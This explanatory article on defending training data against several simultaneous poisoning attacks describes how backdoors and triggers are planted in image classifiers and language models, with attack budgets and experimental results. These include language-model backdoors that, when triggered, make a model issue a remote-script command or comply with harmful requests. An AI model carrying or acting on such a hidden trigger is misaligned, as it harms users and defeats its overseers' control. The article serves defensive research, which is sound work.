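# Defending Training Data Against Several Simultaneous Poisoning Attacks

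## How training data is poisoned, and what several attacks at once change

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. An attacker can mislabel some samples, alter others, or publish new ones where a data collector will pick them up, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's computers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

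Researchers have since built many attacks and defences, but have mostly tested the defences against one attack at a time. A dataset drawn from thousands of websites may contain several attacks at once, planted by one person or by people acting independently. A defence that stops each attack on its own may fail when they are combined.

### What a few altered images can do

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on images paired with labels. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. During training, the computer runs images through the model, uses a loss function to measure how far each prediction is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. One pass over the whole training set is called an epoch, and training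 takes many epochs. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, and using any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss.

Take one picture of a frog. An attacker draws a four-pixel checkerboard in its corner and changes the label from "frog" to "truck". One such picture does little. But suppose the attacker does the same to 500 pictures of all kinds, 1% of the set, the dose that Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, used for this patch. Those 500 pictures have nothing in common except the patch and the label, so the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to tie the patch to "truck". Meanwhile the other 49,500 pictures still teach the ordinary classes. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts:

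minimise (average loss on clean samples) + (average loss on poisoned samples)

The model can do well on both parts at once because ordinary pictures carry no patch. It still recognises ordinary frogs, but it classifies a frog with a patch as a truck. The learned link between the patch and the label "truck" is a backdoor, and the patch is its trigger.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets* and tested it on traffic signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and they relabelled the stop signs that carried them as speed-limit signs. All three resulting models classified more than 90% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit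 sign with 95% confidence.

### Aims, labels and measures

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to ruin the model altogether rather than plant a backdoor. In an early example, the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learns from it starts to throw legitimate mail away. NIST regards such attacks as usually detectable because the damage appears in ordinary accuracy figures.

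A targeted attack changes the model's output on one chosen input, or a handful. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one that makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit when a particular person says it. These attacks barely change overall accuracy, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) treats them as harder to detect. The attacker needs no further access once training is over. A backdoor attacker must also alter the input after training, to add the trigger, but can choose almost any input.

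The frog with the wrong label is a dirty-label attack. A person who looked at the picture would notice the mistake. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. The attacker might, for example, lay faint stripes over pictures of trucks that are labelled as trucks. This suits an attacker who does not control the labelling. In malware detection, for instance, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST. A truck already looks like a truck, so the model relies less on the stripes. One exception, tested by Alex and colleagues, uses an optimised trigger and poisons only 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

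Clean-label poison can also serve a targeted attack, through a method with the name feature collision. The attacker chooses a target image t, which the model should get wrong, and a base image b from the class where t should land. They then search for a new image x that makes this quantity small:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the features that a pre-trained network computes from an image x. The first term pulls x's features towards those of the target. The second, weighted by β, keeps x's pixels close to those of the base image, so that the label looks correct to a person. Training on enough such images teaches the model that the region around the target belongs to the base class. Goldblum and colleagues report that the method is brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

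One of the three numbers that describe how an attack went is the poisoning rate, the fraction of the training set that the attacker poisoned. Here it is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. When there are several attacks, the rate of each one differs from the total rate. The main experiments by Li and colleagues use ten triggers at 1% each, or 10% in total. Taking 10% as the rate of a single attack would overstate tenfold how much data each attacker needed to poison.

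Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them trucks, and the attacker wants images with the patch to be classified as trucks. If the model classifies 9,200 of the original images correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. If it classifies 8,100 of the 9,000 other images as trucks once the patch is added, the ASR is 90%.

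Leaving the trucks out of the calculation changes the ASR. If a model with no backdoor recognises 950 of the 1,000 trucks and mistakes 90 of the 9,000 other images for trucks, its ASR is 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Including the trucks makes it 1,040 out of 10,000, or 10.4%, even though nobody has attacked the model. Alex and colleagues leave out the target class, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that includes it, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. A worse problem for defenders is that they need the trigger to measure ASR. They can directly measure only clean accuracy, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

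### From one attack to several

Ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that dataset builders often let them contribute, because large models need more data than any trusted staff could produce. An attacker could have cheaply controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images and captions from the web, by buying expired domains to which the dataset still pointed. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites this as evidence that poisoning is practical at scale. That share amounts to 40,000 images, and it may be enough for an attack to work. One of the triggers that Alex and colleagues planted in ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images, worked on 68% of test images when 0.01% of the data was poisoned.

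If one stranger can poison training data, so can several. Alex and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that evaluated a defence against multiple simultaneous backdoors, and its method could detect that a model had a backdoor but could not remove it. They put up to seven attacks into one model and lost less than 1% of clean accuracy. Researchers still tend to assume a single attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes one attacker with one target label. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) allows many different triggers, but they all lead to the same label, which leaves out attackers with different goals.

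The defender's problem depends on whether the attacks come from one attacker or several independent ones. A single attacker plants a variety of triggers because they do not know how the victim will train, and they need only one to work. The triggers share one budget of poisoned samples, and the attacker can arrange them so they do not interfere with each other. Independent attackers each have their own budget, so the total amount of poison grows with the number of attackers. None of them knows that total, and they may want different kinds of damage.

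Something like this is already happening on the web. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to poisoned data, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The data includes code with deliberate logic errors. Artists can also use software that embeds disruptive data in their images to stop AI systems from copying their work. A crawler could collect data from both groups, neither of which is trying to plant a backdoor, and also from an attacker who is. In January 2026, it was unclear how many site owners would join the project.

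Li and colleagues distinguish three ways several triggers can enter a model. In a parallel attack, each trigger is added to its own set of samples, and the victim trains once on the whole mixture. Li and colleagues assume that these sets do not overlap, because two independent attackers with low poisoning rates would rarely pick the same image. This is reasonable for two attackers. If each picks 500 of 50,000 images at random, they will share about five. The assumption is less realistic for ten such attackers, since roughly 9% of each attacker's images would also carry another attacker's trigger. Alex and colleagues also assume that each image has at most one trigger.

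In a sequential attack, one attacker poisons some data and the victim trains a model on it. Another attacker then poisons different samples, and the victim continues training the same model with them. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded pre-trained model on new data is exposed to this, since the model and the new data may each contain a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe sequential attackers in their threat model as adding triggers to the same samples, but in their experiments the attackers poison separate samples at different times, so the results apply to attacks on separate samples.

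A hybrid attack stacks several triggers on one sample. The attacker blends them in one at a time, and each new image is 0.25 times the trigger plus 0.75 times the image so far. After four triggers, the original picture keeps about 32% of the weight and the first trigger about 11%, so a hybrid sample can look quite unlike an ordinary one. Alex and colleagues note that the whole stack could be called a single, more complex trigger, so it is debatable whether a hybrid counts as several attacks. They did not test hybrid attacks because they expected a model to learn the stack unusually fast, which would make it easy for their defence to catch.

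### What the defender can do with the data

A defender can act before or after training. Model-side defences start with a trained model and try to reconstruct the trigger, prune the neurons that respond to it, or remove the backdoor by training on clean data. Data-side defences work on the dataset and on how training uses it.

There is some reason to defend at the earlier stage, because later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in November 2026, reports on an experiment by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the text. The poison looked like the notes that programmers attach to code changes, and it taught the models to respond to file paths containing the word "anthropic"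 with a command that runs a remote script. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts contained it. This is a generous way to count, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give the same result if all prompts and attempts were alike.

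Defending training data starts with controlling its sources. The defender restricts who can change the data, records where each sample came from, and checks that files have not changed since someone approved them. These measures work even if the defender does not know what a trigger looks like.

Next, the defender filters the data by scoring the samples and removing suspicious ones. In an early method described in NIST's survey, the defender trains with each sample and discards it if accuracy falls. This can catch poison meant to reduce a model's accuracy, but it would miss backdoor samples, which hardly affect accuracy. Later filters use other signs of poisoning. BaDLoss, the defence from Alex and colleagues, tracks how the loss on each sample changes during training and compares it with the same measurements for a small set of examples known to be unpoisoned.

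The defender can also divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine their predictions by vote. With 50 parts, ten poisoned samples can affect at most ten models, so at least 40 vote as they would have without the attack. This holds whether the samples came from one attacker or ten, which makes the method attractive against several simultaneous attacks. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

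Defending the training data doesn't help if someone tampers with the model's parameters directly. Abbasi and colleagues treat this as a separate attack route that requires checks on the model files themselves.

A defender first lists the channels through which someone could corrupt the dataset and estimates how many samples an attacker could reach through each. Closing channels comes before filtering, because poisoned samples that never enter the dataset don't have to be detected. Filtering then targets the poison that got in anyway, and the defender must decide how much good data to lose along with it. Mathematical guarantees come next, because each holds only up to a stated amount of poison and the defender needs some idea of how much could remain. Finally, the defender tests the result by attacking it with several methods at once, using full knowledge of the defence.

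## Listing the attacker's channels and setting a budget

For each channel, the defender lists who could use it, how much money or effort they would need, what traces they would leave, and how many samples they could poison. This number of samples is the attacker's budget for the channel.

### The channels

Anyone who assigns labels, such as a paid annotator, can change them with almost no effort, since typing "truck" is as easy as typing "frog". The budget is the number of images that one annotator handles. A second annotator can find pictures that don't match their labels, but honest mistakes look the same, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. Many wrong labels are stronger evidence if they come from one account or replace the same correct label with the same wrong one.

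To change inputs, an attacker needs write access to the files or control of the place the collector downloads them from. Pasting a patch onto pictures takes a few lines of code. Feature collision takes more work, because the attacker needs a pre-trained network and a separate search for every image. If the labels stay correct, comparing pictures with labels may reveal nothing. A defender who kept a checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents) of the original file can detect the change, unless the attacker altered the file before the first download.

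Insertion needs the least access. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get text into training data by posting it through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites. Outsiders can't control what the collector keeps, so the paper also presents a way to estimate how much of this text survives crawling and filtering. The budget should count only what survives. An attacker who posts 5,000 comments, 4% of which survive, has inserted 200 samples. The defender can inspect all 200 in the dataset, usually with a web address and a date, but nothing marks them as hostile.

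Anyone with write access to the data can delete samples, and website owners can take pages down before a crawler arrives. An attacker might remove most pictures of frogs in snow so that the model handles them badly, or remove correct examples that would have counteracted another poison. A filter can't score missing samples, so the defender has to check for deletions using a record of what they originally collected.

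Replacement combines a deletion with an insertion, so the size of the dataset stays the same. Counting the samples would reveal 500 insertions or 500 deletions, but not 500 replacements. The buyers of expired domains, mentioned above, use this channel when they serve a different image at a URL already in the dataset. They have to pay for the domain, and comparing the image with a checksum recorded when the URL was listed would reveal the change.

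In image-text data, a caption takes the place of the label, and an attacker may control only one half of the pair. LAION-400M contains captions and links to the images, so someone who buys an expired domain can change the picture but not the caption. Someone who edits a web page before the crawl can change both. Rewriting captions is as easy as changing labels, and swapping pictures is easy for whoever runs the server. If only one half changes, the two may no longer match, and the defender can check for this with a pre-trained model that scores how well a picture fits its caption. This check is weak because many unpoisoned captions on the web fit badly, a small trigger hardly affects the score, and an attacker who controls both halves can make them match.

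An attacker who tampers with the image half may need to poison a larger share of the data than some tests use. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that take both pictures and text, some image triggers did poorly at a poisoning rate of 1%, but all of them reached a high ASR at about 5%. A defender who tested only at 1% might wrongly conclude that the image half was safe.

### How channels combine

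Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attacker's powers as constraints. If a sample has image x and label y, the altered versions x̃ and ỹ must satisfy

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ν

and the attacker may alter at most n samples. The first constraint means that no pixel value moves by more than ε, and the second limits the change in the label. Setting ε to zero leaves only label changes, and setting ν to zero leaves only input changes. For replacement, Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker remove up to n samples and put in the same number of arbitrary ones. The dataset keeps its size in both versions, so a defender who worries about insertion or deletion alone has to add a limit for each.

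An attacker with several channels may use only one. If a single defence withstands label changes alone and also withstands insertion alone, it holds whichever of the two the attacker picks, even if the defender doesn't know which. Two different defences, one for each channel, are enough only if they also work when the defender runs them together.

The attacker may instead use several channels on different samples. Consider a classifier that finds the 21 training images most similar to a new picture and takes a majority vote of their labels. For one picture of a frog, the vote is 13 to 8 for "frog" over "truck". Relabelling two of the frogs as trucks makes it 11 to 10, so the answer is still "frog". Inserting two similar images labelled "truck", which push two frogs out of the nearest 21, has the same effect. If the attacker does both, the vote is 9 to 12 and the answer is "truck". The defence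 withstands each channel alone at this budget, but fails against both together because they reduce the same margin.

Using several channels on the same sample can defeat a defence in another way. Suppose the defender has a trusted list of image checksums and labels. They restore the label of any image whose checksum is on the list and leave other labels alone. If the attacker changes only the label, the defender changes it back. If the attacker changes only one pixel, the checksum no longer matches, but the label is still right and one pixel hardly affects training. If the attacker changes both, the defender can't find the checksum and the wrong label stays. The defender could discard every image that isn't on the list, but would then lose all legitimate new images too.

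Two changes to one sample can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In a simple linear model, a sample's pull on the parameters includes the product of its input and its label, xy. If the attacker shifts x by δ and y by η, the product becomes

(x + δ)(y + η) = xy + δy + ηx + δη

The last term appears only when both change. If x and y are both 1 and both shifts are 2, either change alone raises the product by 2, but the two together raise it by 8. Changing both uses no more of the attacker's budget than changing one, since Sosnin and colleagues count a sample once against n even if both its image and its label have changed.

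*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters inputs and labels together. It targets federated learning, where participants train on their own private data and send only model updates to a central server, which averages them. The attacker trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes images for a requested label, and a discriminator learns to tell real pairs of image and label from generated ones. The attacker relabels real images of one class, the source, as another, the target, and trains the discriminator to accept these pairs as real. Other real images keep their correct labels. The generator learns to produce pairs that the discriminator accepts, so a request for the target class produces images that look like the source class. On photographs of power lines, a request for "corrosion" might produce something like a bird's nest, already mislabeled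 as corrosion.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three industrial image datasets with 20 participants, 40% of them malicious. From round 50 of 200, the malicious participants trained only on poisoned samples. The attack has no trigger, so ASR here means the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class. ASR averaged 83.97%. The abstract reports this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, but the improvement in the detailed results is between 15.57% and 30.8%. Accuracy on the main task fell by less than nine percentage points. ASR still averaged 67.17% against three defences, each tested on a different dataset.

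The attack worked best with a moderate amount of generator training. With too little, the images had few features of the source class and the attack was weak. With too much, the images were so close to real source images that the attack amounted to ordinary label changes, and the attack success rate fell again. This suggests that changing images and labels together worked better than changing labels alone, at least for an attacker with 40% of the participants. The server can't check images against labels because it never receives the images.

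### Why the budget needs a count

Researchers usually state an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most work on backdoors assumes an outsider who controls 5% of the data or less, whereas a malicious model builder could poison any share of it. To work out how many samples the attacker had to produce, the defender also needs to know the size of the dataset. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a rate of 1% means 100 poisoned samples for one task, 133 for another and 200 for a third.

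In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

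Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

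The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A defender who assumed that an attacker needs to control 0.0035% of the training text would have expected the largest model to require about 5,400 documents.

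Fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. They fitted this curve to the results:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

Here n is the dataset size and m is the number of poisoned samples. By this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

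Later fine-tuning experiments also show that the number of poisoned samples matters, but the threshold differs between studies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts it at around 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples in any of their 161 runs, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. The threshold also depends on training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% ASR rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update.

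The main experiment also tested an easy behaviour, writing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that normally turns such a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with the German backdoor, 100 corrective examples brought the ASR of GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. Those examples targeted the planted behaviour by showing the model answering German questions in English, so a defender who didn't know the behaviour couldn't have written them.

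A harder behaviour needed far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the experiment described earlier, which trained a model to produce a command that runs a remote script. With 250 documents, the ASR after clean post-training was 0% in all five runs. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, it was 0.6% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The larger model trained on more clean text, so poison made up a smaller share of its data (0.025% against 0.07%), but this didn't protect it. The 0.6% and 20.8% figures each come from a single run.

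Model size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability to backdoors either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), backdoors that cause misclassification worked nearly every time on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama-3.1-8B was among the models most susceptible to backdoors that stop a model from refusing requests.

No single number is safe for all behaviours, so the defender should base the budget on what an attacker can reach. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting data into the training set at all was already the attacker's main difficulty. Someone who can get one web page included can always make the page longer, so for text it makes sense to limit the tokens from each source as well as the number of documents.

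The percentage still matters when an attacker wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × r^a

Here r is the poisoning rate, and C and a depend on the model and how long it trains. Adding clean data lowers r and so reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that under ordinary smoothness assumptions a would normally be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and in one version of their simplified model a is below 1, so halving the rate would remove less than half of the damage.

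### A worked budget

A finished dataset of 50,000 images might have three channels open to attackers. No annotator handled more than 500 images, so one dishonest annotator could change at most 500 labels. No website supplied more than 300 images, so the owner of one site could alter at most 300. The public upload form accepts 200 samples per account, and neither the annotators nor the website owners handle these samples.

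| Entry | Samples | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes by one annotator | 500 | 1.0% |
| Input changes by one website owner | 300 | 0.6% |
| Insertion through one account | 200 | 0.4% |
| Total with no overlap | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Total with the greatest possible overlap | 700 | 1.4% |

The lower total applies if all 300 altered pictures are among the 500 with wrong labels. If k pictures have both changes, the number of poisoned samples is 1,000 − k, where k ranges from 0 to 300. If the annotator and the website owner choose pictures at random, about three would have both changes (500 × 300 ÷ 49,800), for a total of about 997.

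If a defence depends only on the number of poisoned samples, the defender should plan for 1,000, because the attackers may all poison different samples. The defender should also test the case with 700, because 300 of those samples have both an altered picture and a wrong label, and a defence that passed separate tests of the two channels could fail on them.

These totals assume one dishonest person per channel. If someone opens three upload accounts, insertion rises to 600 samples and the total to 1,400, or 2.8% if the finished dataset still has 50,000 images. If the defender instead adds 450,000 images from a source that none of these people can tamper with, the original total falls from 2% to 0.2% of the dataset but is still 1,000 samples. The ImageNet trigger mentioned earlier, planted at a rate of 0.01%, needed only about 120 samples.

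## How several attacks behave inside one model

The budget in the previous section adds up poisoned samples as if each attack worked as well alongside others as it does alone, so it would overstate the danger if attacks interfered with each other. In most experiments they don't, and one model learns nearly all of the attacks while still classifying ordinary inputs well. Attacks do seem to interfere when similar triggers have different target labels, and when they reach the model one after another.

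### Up to seven attacks on one dataset

Alex and colleagues compared attacks alone and together on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, and Imagenette. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes of unequal size, and Imagenette has about 9,500 training images from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

Two of the seven attacks change a corner of the image. One adds the four-pixel checkerboard described earlier, and the other adds a single pixel. Two more blend a faint pattern into the whole image, either random noise or a grid of dimples. Another two leave the labels correct. One lays stripes over images of one class, and the other, Narcissus, adds an optimised pattern to just 25 images. The frequency attack alters the image's frequency components, which adds a fine ripple across the whole image.

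Narcissus appears only on CIFAR-10, because its trigger is hard to optimise for images of varying size. Imagenette also lacks the one-pixel attack, because a model would struggle to learn such a small trigger in such large images. This leaves six attacks on GTSRB and five on Imagenette.

No image carried more than one trigger. Alex and colleagues drew the target labels at random, so two attacks could share a target. They kept each attack at its full poisoning rate when combining it with the others. They also doubled the pattern's strength at test time for the noise, dimple and stripe attacks, which probably raised the ASR.

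The table gives each attack's ASR, in per cent, with no defence. The clean accuracy under "alone" is the average over the models that each contain a single attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 alone | CIFAR-10 together | GTSRB alone | GTSRB together | Imagenette alone | Imagenette together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 92.93 | 91.58 | 90.37 | 93.22 | 71.75 | 49.66 |
| Single pixel | 67.12 | 34.97 | 1.00 | 93.11 | – | – |
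| Random noise | 99.99 | 99.27 | 98.50 | 99.74 | 72.66 | 71.16 |
| Dimples | 99.88 | 96.74 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 94.90 | 95.53 |
| Stripes | 18.90 | 45.36 | 56.95 | 49.36 | 79.35 | 56.51 |
| Narcissus | 75.60 | 99.93 | – | – | – | – |
| Frequency | 99.97 | 99.98 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 51.53 | 91.18 |
| Average ASR | 79.20 | 81.12 | 74.41 | 89.24 | 74.04 | 72.81 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.89 | 91.76 | 97.63 | 97.09 | 91.02 | 90.85 |

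Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on every dataset. When the attacks shared a model, their average ASR was 81.12% on CIFAR-10, 89.24% on GTSRB and 72.81% on Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 and Imagenette averages are within two points of those for attacks run alone.

Individual attacks changed much more than the average did. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack worked on 1% of test images when used alone and on 93% when combined with the other five attacks. A defender who had tested it only by itself would have dismissed it as harmless. Its increase accounts for the whole rise in the GTSRB average, since the other five attacks averaged 89.1% alone and 88.5% when all six were combined.

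It isn't clear why the single-pixel attack gained so much. The checkerboard also sits in a corner, so training on it may have made the model more sensitive to small changes there. But the same two attacks were present on CIFAR-10, where the single-pixel attack fell from 67% to 35%. Alex and colleagues give one figure per attack and don't report how much it varied over repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

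The amount of poison on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. Alex and colleagues put the total at about 8%, but the rates in their appendix, 1% for each of six attacks and 0.05% for Narcissus, add up to 6.05%. They also mention a 3% rate on CIFAR-10 in the appendix, but none of the attacks they list has that rate. If one of the six attacks actually ran at 3%, the total would be 8.05%, which would explain both the 8% total and the 3% rate. For GTSRB and Imagenette, the listed rates match the stated totals of 10% and 9%.

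Several attacks can also coexist at much lower poisoning rates. On ImageNet, five attacks together poisoned 0.28% of the images and reached an average attack success rate of 88.57%.

### Ten triggers and three labelling schemes

Li and colleagues planted ten triggers in CIFAR-10 at once and averaged the results over four networks. The triggers include patches, noise, stripes, photo filters, slight warping (WaNet) and Dynamic, which a neural network generates differently for each image. All the attacks are dirty-label and follow one of three labelling schemes.

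In the All2One scheme, every triggered image gets the same label. In All2All, the label moves to the next class on the list, so a triggered frog is labeled as a horse and a triggered horse as a ship. The formula for All2Random draws a new random label for each image, but presumably each trigger had one randomly chosen target, because two of the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.73% and a model couldn't predict labels drawn separately for each image.

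| Poisoning rate per trigger | Images per trigger | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.05% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

These are average ASRs over the ten triggers. Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96.2% throughout.

At the highest poisoning rate, the attacks worked almost as well together as alone. On ResNet-18, one of the networks, the ten triggers averaged a success rate of 97.95% together and 97.96% alone. Clean accuracy was 92.88% with all ten triggers and averaged 93.11% with one. Li and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 10% for both cases. If each solo attack used the full 10%, the triggers did about as well together with a tenth as much poisoned data each.

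The drop in attack success at low poisoning rates is weak evidence that the attacks interfere with each other. Li and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the triggers, since almost all of them fail together under All2All. But they compared solo and joint attacks only at the 10% rate, so interference may still have contributed to the drop at lower rates. All2All is also a harder task, because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the original class. With ten images per trigger and ten classes, it sees about one example of each combination.

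Some triggers need very little poison even when other attacks are present in the same model. Under All2One, Dynamic reached an attack success rate of 90.28% with ten poisoned images, while WaNet reached 5.43%. The average of 33.25% would therefore mislead a defender who doesn't know which triggers to expect.

Image size also affects ASR. When Li and colleagues cut the total poisoning rate from 10% to 1% on 20 ImageNet classes, the ASR under All2One fell from 96% to 65% for a pattern blended over the whole picture and from 94% to 8% for a small checkerboard.

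The clearest sign of interference in these experiments comes from two similar-looking triggers, the checkerboard from *BadNets* and Adv, a slightly perturbed version of it. Their ASRs were 100% and 99.75% when both had the same target. With random targets, these ASRs fell to 51.61% and 41.76%, while those of the other eight triggers stayed above 88%.

Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily disturb fixed patterns. A more specific explanation is that the model could hardly tell the two checkerboards apart. It would then assign images with either one sometimes to one target and sometimes to the other, and the two ASRs would add up to a little under 100%. They add up to 93%, and to between 90% and 96% on each of the four networks. Under All2All, where both triggers follow the same rule, both ASRs stay above 92%. Independent attackers who happen to choose similar triggers may therefore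 weaken each other, but a defender can't count on this.

### When one attack follows another

To test sequential attacks, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and introduced a new trigger every ten epochs. The one-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 91.85% when it was new to 40.95% after the checkerboard attack, and to 2.48% after the next attack, an optimised patch called Trojan. Most of the other triggers also weakened as later ones were introduced, an effect Li and colleagues call overwriting.

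The model may simply have forgotten the one-pixel trigger. In the paper's formulas, earlier poisoned samples stay in the dataset when the next attacker arrives. If they also stayed in the experiment, it is odd that the trigger vanished, because it reached 94.53% when the same network trained on all ten triggers together. If they didn't stay, the model no longer saw the trigger, which could explain the forgetting. Li and colleagues report no control run in which training continued without a new trigger, so it is hard to tell forgetting from overwriting.

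Some weakened backdoors came back. The checkerboard's ASR had dropped to 45%, but it returned to 100% after the Dynamic attack, although nobody had planted the checkerboard again. Li and colleagues treat this as cross-activation, in which one trigger activates another's backdoor. They also report that the Trojan trigger activated the Dynamic backdoor 93.66% of the time, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time. Both triggers are optimised, and the researchers suspect that their pixel patterns are similar.

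The evidence for cross-activation is somewhat muddled because Li and colleagues use the same figure, 100%, for two different effects: how often the Dynamic trigger activates the checkerboard's backdoor, and the checkerboard's own ASR after the Dynamic attack. The first effect lets an attacker succeed with the wrong trigger. The second means that another attacker's poison has made the original trigger work again, so a defender who found that a known trigger no longer worked could not assume that its backdoor was gone.

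Li and colleagues propose three mechanisms, which they call preliminary and which remain conjectures:

- **Dominance.** Triggers with strong, visible features dominate training and overwrite fainter ones.
- **Shared features.** Similar triggers use some of the same neurons, so they interfere with each other or activate each other's backdoors.
- **Residual memory.** Traces of an old trigger remain in the model's parameters after it stops working, and a related pattern can revive them.

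The paper's results count against dominance as a general rule. It names the checkerboard as a dominant trigger and WaNet as a weak one, yet when all ten triggers were trained together with random targets, the checkerboard reached 52% and WaNet 97%. Shared features fit this result better than dominance does, since the checkerboard competed with a near-copy and WaNet did not.

Some evidence from language models supports residual memory. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attackers who poison successive stages of training after pretraining. Alignment training, a later stage that teaches the model to respond as people prefer, deactivated backdoors from the fine-tuning stage but did not eliminate them.

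### Triggers that one attacker designs together

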